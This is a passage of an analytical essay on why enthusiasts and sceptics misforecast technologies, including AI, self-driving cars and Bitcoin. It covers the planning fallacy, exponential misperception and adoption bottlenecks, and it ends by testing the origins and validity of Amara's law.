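In a later experiment, students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish a piece of coursework. About 71% of their remarks described how they planned to do the work, 7% concerned their past experience, and 3% possible problems. When the researchers asked about an earlier delay, students tended to blame something temporary, outside their control and specific to that project. A delay explained this way seems irrelevant to the next project.

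The self-driving car forecasts of 2016 fit this pattern well, since Ford, Lyft and Tesla were all predicting their own progress. Todd's finding that what AI company leaders promised in six months took six to eighteen also fits. The students took 1.6 times as long as they predicted, and at that rate, work predicted to take six months would take about ten.

However, the planning fallacy doesn't explain the optimistic forecasts in METR's 2025 trial of coding tools. A developer who underestimates every task by 40% will do so with and without AI, so the predicted percentage saving stays the same. The economists and machine-learning experts in that study were also more optimistic than the developers, although they weren't doing the work. The fallacy doesn't explain Bitcoin price targets either, because they don't involve a project that could run late.

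### Extending one technology's growth to every field

Computer chips improved exponentially for decades, and some enthusiasts concluded that other things would too. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that people were adding "almost a half a year every year" to human life expectancy. He predicted that within ten years they would be adding more than a year every year, so that a person's remaining life expectancy would rise faster than the person aged. Luu points out that life expectancy was rising by only about 0.2 years a year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Much of the worldwide gain came from preventing unusually early deaths, which is little evidence that the longest-lived people can live longer. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved his predicted date to 2029.

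Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock* (1970) listed top travel speeds of 100 mph in the 1880s, 400 in 1938 and 800 by 1958, followed by 18,000 in orbit, and invited readers to continue the series. Airliners still fly at less than 800 mph. In 1998 the futurist Patrick Dixon saw the price of telephone lines falling and predicted that homes would have a huge number of them by 2005.

Albright's review supports this explanation, because Kahn and Wiener's forecasts for 2000 did well in computing, where the trend continued, and much worse elsewhere. The explanation may also apply to green hydrogen. Someone who expected its cost to fall as fast as solar panel costs would have been far too optimistic, but nobody has shown that the tournament's forecasters reasoned that way.

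### Promises that attract money

Researchers in the sociology of expectations study the effects of promises about technology, as well as whether they come true. Nobody can test a technology that doesn't exist yet, so its developers have to attract money, staff and partners by describing what it will do. A team that promises little may never get started. The projects the public hears about will therefore tend to make large promises, even if every founder is sincere.

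Some founders aren't sincere in their forecasts. Buehler and colleagues note that the backers of large construction projects may deliberately underestimate time and cost to win political approval. Whatever the motive, a promise can become a target once other people have planned around it, as Moore's law did for chip makers.

Incentives could explain why Bitcoin owners publish high price targets, though belief in Bitcoin could explain both the targets and the purchases. Incentives are also a poor guide to the size of a forecaster's error. The heads of AI companies have more to gain from optimism than almost anyone, yet Todd found that they overestimated AI progress only slightly, while superforecasters, who had nothing to sell, underestimated it by more.

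People can also be too optimistic without any such incentive. In another study, Buehler and colleagues told some students that the purpose was to check their predictions against what happened, and told others only that it was about student activities. The two groups were equally overoptimistic. METR's economists could earn money for an accurate forecast, but their forecasts were still far off.

### From capability straight to effect

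Enthusiasts often assume that once a technology works, its benefits will soon follow. Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026), an economics column, argues that technologists overlook the obstacles in between. A customer's purchasing department has to approve a new product, the product has to work with existing systems, and employees with their own routines have to be persuaded to use it. These obstacles are ordinary, but each takes time to overcome.

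Digital music is its main example. MP3 compression made songs small enough to send over the internet, and the file-sharing service Napster showed that people wanted to get music that way. But there were no suitable licences and no convenient way to pay. Other firms and standards bodies had to negotiate royalties, pool patents and build shops such as iTunes before legal sales could grow. Subscription streaming took years longer. Someone looking at the lawsuits and falling revenues of the Napster period could reasonably have concluded that the technology's importance was exaggerated.

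American factories went through a similar process with electricity. Many owners first replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power around the building. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory to suit the flow of work. Economists call such changes complementary because they make the new technology much more valuable.

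For a firm adopting AI, the complementary changes include deciding which tasks to hand over, who checks the results and what the people who did the work will do instead. In *AI's anti-change agents*, Peck (2026) reports executives saying that most companies have bought AI tools without working out what to do next. In *The Organizational AI Gap*, Mollick (2026) reports hearing from executives that a few teams of two or three people have become ten to a hundred times as productive, but that this has led to infighting and strain instead of a company-wide boom.

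Executives' estimates may be as inflated as the ones METR checked, but suppose a firm of 10,000 people does have five three-person teams, each doing fifty times its previous work. That is equivalent to 735 extra employees, so output should rise by about 7%. It will rise by less if legal, marketing and sales staff can't keep up with what the teams produce.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) generalise this in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they argue that the pace of the transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast the technology improves. They give the example of a drug that takes four years to discover and eight to test. Making discovery ten times as fast reduces the total only from 12 years to 8.4.

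They think sceptics who point to clinical trials have correctly found the bottleneck, but should then ask whether testing could be faster. Many enthusiasts argue instead that a superintelligent system would remove such obstacles by itself, a claim that none of the scored forecasts can test.

The evidence so far mostly favours Kapoor and colleagues. Coding agents increased the amount of code firms produced without a significant rise in finished tasks, and AI has had no large effect on GDP. AI companies' revenue is harder to reconcile with their view, since it grew much faster than forecast. But a firm can pay for a tool long before it has reorganised around it, so revenue could grow quickly while AI's effects stay small.

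### Reading fast growth as slow growth

Sceptics make the more basic mistake of underestimating exponential growth. Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, asked people to extend exponentially growing series of numbers by intuition. Often, two-thirds of the participants gave answers below a tenth of the correct value. In the series 3, 9, 27, 81, for example, the number five steps later is 19,683, so such an answer would be under 2,000. Participants underestimated faster-growing series even more, and explaining exponential growth to them didn't help.

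Todd made a milder form of this error by thinking about benchmark scores partly in points instead of multiples. He says he had corrected this by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate.

This explanation fits the respondents to AI Digest's revenue question less well. Many expected revenue to double or triple, so they were thinking in multiples, but their multiples were too small. People who know about exponential growth can also overestimate growth, as Bitcoin forecasters did if they assumed its long-run growth rate would hold every year.

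Todd's other error was to forecast halfway between the old trend and a faster new one. Suppose the old trend implies a score of 20%, the new one implies 60%, and each seems equally likely to hold. A forecast of 40% will miss by 20 points either way. Choosing one of the trends will miss by either nothing or 40 points, so the compromise is no worse on average, but it hides the forecaster's belief that the score will be near 20% or near 60%. A forecast with half its probability near each score would be more honest and would have allowed for what happened. Todd adds that he gave too little weight to a third possibility, that progress would speed up again.

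Forecasts like these are sceptical only if others expect more. Todd was more enthusiastic than most of the expert panel on the same questions, but still made forecasts that were too low.

### Choosing past failures for comparison

Earlier bold claims about AI have a discouraging record. Open Philanthropy (2016) quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who guessed in 1959 that a "really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5, which meant between about 1972 and 1989. In the talk where he made his chess prediction, Herbert Simon said that within ten years a computer would write music that critics valued.

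It is usually good advice to consult past cases. In one of Buehler, Griffin and Ross's experiments, students' optimism disappeared when the researchers had them connect relevant past experiences with their predictions. But it can be hard to know which past cases are relevant. In 2022, a forecaster estimating the chance of an AI gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad could have looked at sixty years of failed promises about thinking machines, or at recent benchmarks, on which AI had been beating expectations. The two comparisons would have led to very different probabilities.

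Missed forecast dates are also weaker evidence against a technology than they look. They show that earlier forecasters were wrong about timing, but any invention that takes a long time will have a record of failed forecasts until it arrives. For example, a computer beat the world chess champion 29 years after Simon's deadline.

Outsiders may be especially prone to this error. When Buehler and colleagues asked people to predict when other students would finish their work, these observers relied more on past experience than the students had, and overestimated how long it would take. This resembles a sceptic's error about somebody else's technology, but nobody has measured how many of the sceptical AI forecasts came from this kind of comparison.

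### Hard for people, hard for machines

People also judge how soon a machine will do something by how hard they find it themselves. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that it was easier to make a computer play draughts like an adult than to give it the perception and movement of a one-year-old.

Mathematics is the clearest recent example. Very few people could hope to solve a Millennium Prize problem, and AI researchers' median forecast for when AI would solve one was about 2054. According to Mollick, betting markets in autumn 2026 still pointed to 2035 for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and one leading mathematician thought it would take until at least 2050, but the proof came weeks later.

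Enthusiasts can assume that a task will be easy to automate because people learn it easily. Most adults can learn to drive in a few months, which may have made automated driving seem nearly solved in 2016.

Kapoor and colleagues suggest that how easily someone can verify success is a better guide. A computer can check a proof, so developers can have a model make a vast number of attempts and keep the ones that work. No such check exists for whether a research paper is worth reading. When the researchers had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones.

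This explains the surprises in mathematics better than how hard a task is for people. But sceptics should be careful about relying on the gap, because the one Todd expected between solving set problems and having new ideas closed within two years in mathematics.

### Vague claims, unexamined errors and publicity

Enthusiasts and sceptics can also both make claims too vague to be proved wrong, so they never discover their mistakes. Luu calls the predictions in John Naisbitt's bestseller *Megatrends* "horoscope-like". He found only one concrete prediction in the part he read, and it was wrong. A sceptic who calls something a bubble without saying when it will burst can't be proved wrong either.

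Luu also found that the poor forecasters in his review rarely examined their errors. They tended to pick out a few predictions that had come true, or sounded as if they had, and use them to promote their next ones.

Forecasters can study past errors and still draw the wrong lesson from them. The physicist Gerard O'Neill devoted more space to earlier futurists' mistakes than anyone else Luu reviewed. He noticed that they had underestimated how quickly spaceflight would develop, so he predicted faster progress. In 1981 he forecast that a fleet of 1990s spacecraft could carry several hundred million people a year, and that many space colonies would exist by about 2010. He corrected for the direction of past errors without asking whether the conditions that caused those errors still held.

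The most extreme forecasts then get the most publicity. Suppose a product will have 50 million users, and 100 people's forecasts of that number scatter evenly around it with a standard deviation of 10 million. On average, the highest forecast will be about 75 million and the lowest about 25 million. A journalist who quotes those two will give readers an enthusiast and a sceptic who are both badly wrong, even though the group as a whole was unbiased.

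Enthusiasts and sceptics both misjudge partly because, by definition, their forecasts are far from the typical one. Whenever the typical forecast is about right, both groups must be wrong. This can't explain the errors in the AI forecasts, where the typical forecast was too low.

### Where Amara's law came from

Amara's law seems to combine several of these causes. It is named after Roy Amara, president of the Institute for the Future, a Californian research organisation. Futility Closet's *Amara's Law* (2026) quotes him as saying in 1978 that people "tend to overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run" and underestimate it in the long run. The date is uncertain. Ridley's *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…* reports that colleagues thought Amara had been saying it since some time in the 1960s or 1970s.

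He may not have been the first to say this. In 1965 the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider quoted a similar saying and called it "a modern maxim". Bill Gates published another version in 1996, according to the quotation site WIST (2023). Ridley later added his own dates in a passage of his book *How Innovation Works* that appears in Zender's reading notes.

| Version | People expect too much | People expect too little |
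|---|---|---|
| Licklider, 1965 | One year ahead | Five or ten years ahead |
| Amara, 1978 | In the short run | In the long run |
| Gates, 1996 | Two years ahead | Ten years ahead |
| Ridley | In the first ten years | In the first twenty years |

The versions of Amara's law conflict over ten-year forecasts. Ridley thinks forecasts are about right at fifteen years, so a ten-year forecast should still be a little too high, while Licklider and Gates would expect it to be too low. Amara's own wording doesn't define the short run, so a defender can decide after the event when it ended. Licklider was also talking about what people can do with a technology, while Amara was talking about its effect.

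### Turning the law into a prediction

The law can be tested if it refers to forecasts made at the same time about the same technology. Forecasts for the next few years should be too high on average, and forecasts for later decades too low. The sample has to include technologies that failed, since their long-run effect was smaller than people expected.

Arithmetic alone can produce this pattern. Suppose a technology has 1 million users and the number doubles every year, while a forecaster expects it to grow by 5 million a year. After one year the forecast is 6 million and the true figure is 2 million. After four years the forecast is still too high, at 21 million compared with 16 million, but after five it is too low, at 26 million compared with 32 million. The forecaster has made two mistakes, expecting too much growth at the start and expecting the same number of new users every year. A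 forecaster who expects the first year's gain of 1 million to repeat makes only the second mistake, and their forecast is never too high.

| Forecast | Horizon | Kind of quantity | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI benchmarks, 2022 tournament | Up to three years | Capability | Too low |
| AI companies' revenue in 2025 | One year | Use | Too low |
| Time saved by AI coding tools, 2025 | Months | Effect | Too high |
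| AI's effect on GDP by 2026 | One to two years | Effect | About right |
| Carbon removed by direct air capture | Two years | Use | Too high |
| Self-driving taxis, 2016 | Five years | Use | Too high |
| Blockchain's share of GDP, 2015 | Ten years | Use | Too high |
| Kahn and Wiener's innovations, 1967 | 33 years | Capability | Too high |

Amara's law says that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. The short-run half fails for AI benchmarks and revenue, which forecasters underestimated over one to three years. It fits carbon capture, coding tools and taxis better. The long-run half looks worse, since more than half of the innovations Kahn and Wiener predicted failed to arrive on time, and Kurzweil's predictions for ten and twenty years ahead were also often too optimistic.

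But lists of old predictions are biased against the claim that people underestimate technology's long-run effects, because they contain only what somebody predicted. Digitopoly points out that nobody in 1995 could have designed the commercial internet of 2025, which grew out of experiments by hundreds of thousands of firms and users. A forecaster could be wrong about most items on a list and still underestimate technology's total effect if the most important developments weren't on it.

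The best evidence that forecasters underestimate technologies in the long run concerns adoption, which often follows an S-curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, shows that the standard ways of fitting such a curve to early data underestimate its final level, and can do so even when 30% of the curve is visible. The cause is statistical, so it would affect even a forecaster with no psychological bias. Wagenvoort also notes that energy forecasts have systematically underestimated the technologies most important for replacing fossil fuels.

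This supports the law only for technologies that succeed. Wagenvoort's 120 historical examples all had to show a complete S-curve, which excludes technologies that stalled early. Even successful technologies aren't always underestimated. Wagenvoort's forecast for solar power in 2050 is higher than nearly all the scenarios in the UN climate panel's latest assessment, but the forecast for wind is below many of them.

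Fye and colleagues found that events were as likely to come earlier than predicted as later. This seems to count against Amara's law, which implies that developments expected soon will come late and those expected in the distant future will come early. But if the sample mixes both kinds of forecast, their errors could cancel out and produce the same result. A proper test would compare the errors at each forecast horizon and count the predicted events that never happened.

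### What remains of the law

Amara's law fails as a rule about technology in general, but it is more useful as a rule about the effects of technologies that eventually succeed. Digitopoly traces both halves of the law to the same habit of looking at the technology and ignoring the economy around it. Forecasters overestimate short-run effects because they overlook the changes that firms and customers have to make, and they underestimate long-run effects because they overlook what becomes possible once many of those changes are in place. For example, broadband, smartphones and subscription payments together allowed streaming to replace downloaded songs.

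That account predicts a delay between capability and effect, not disappointing capability, so the AI benchmark results don't contradict it. The revenue results are harder to reconcile with it, because customers bought AI much sooner than forecasters expected, despite the obstacles.

The narrower law is also little help in deciding what to do about a disappointing technology. It applies only to technologies that succeed, and in the disappointing years these can look much like ones that will fail.
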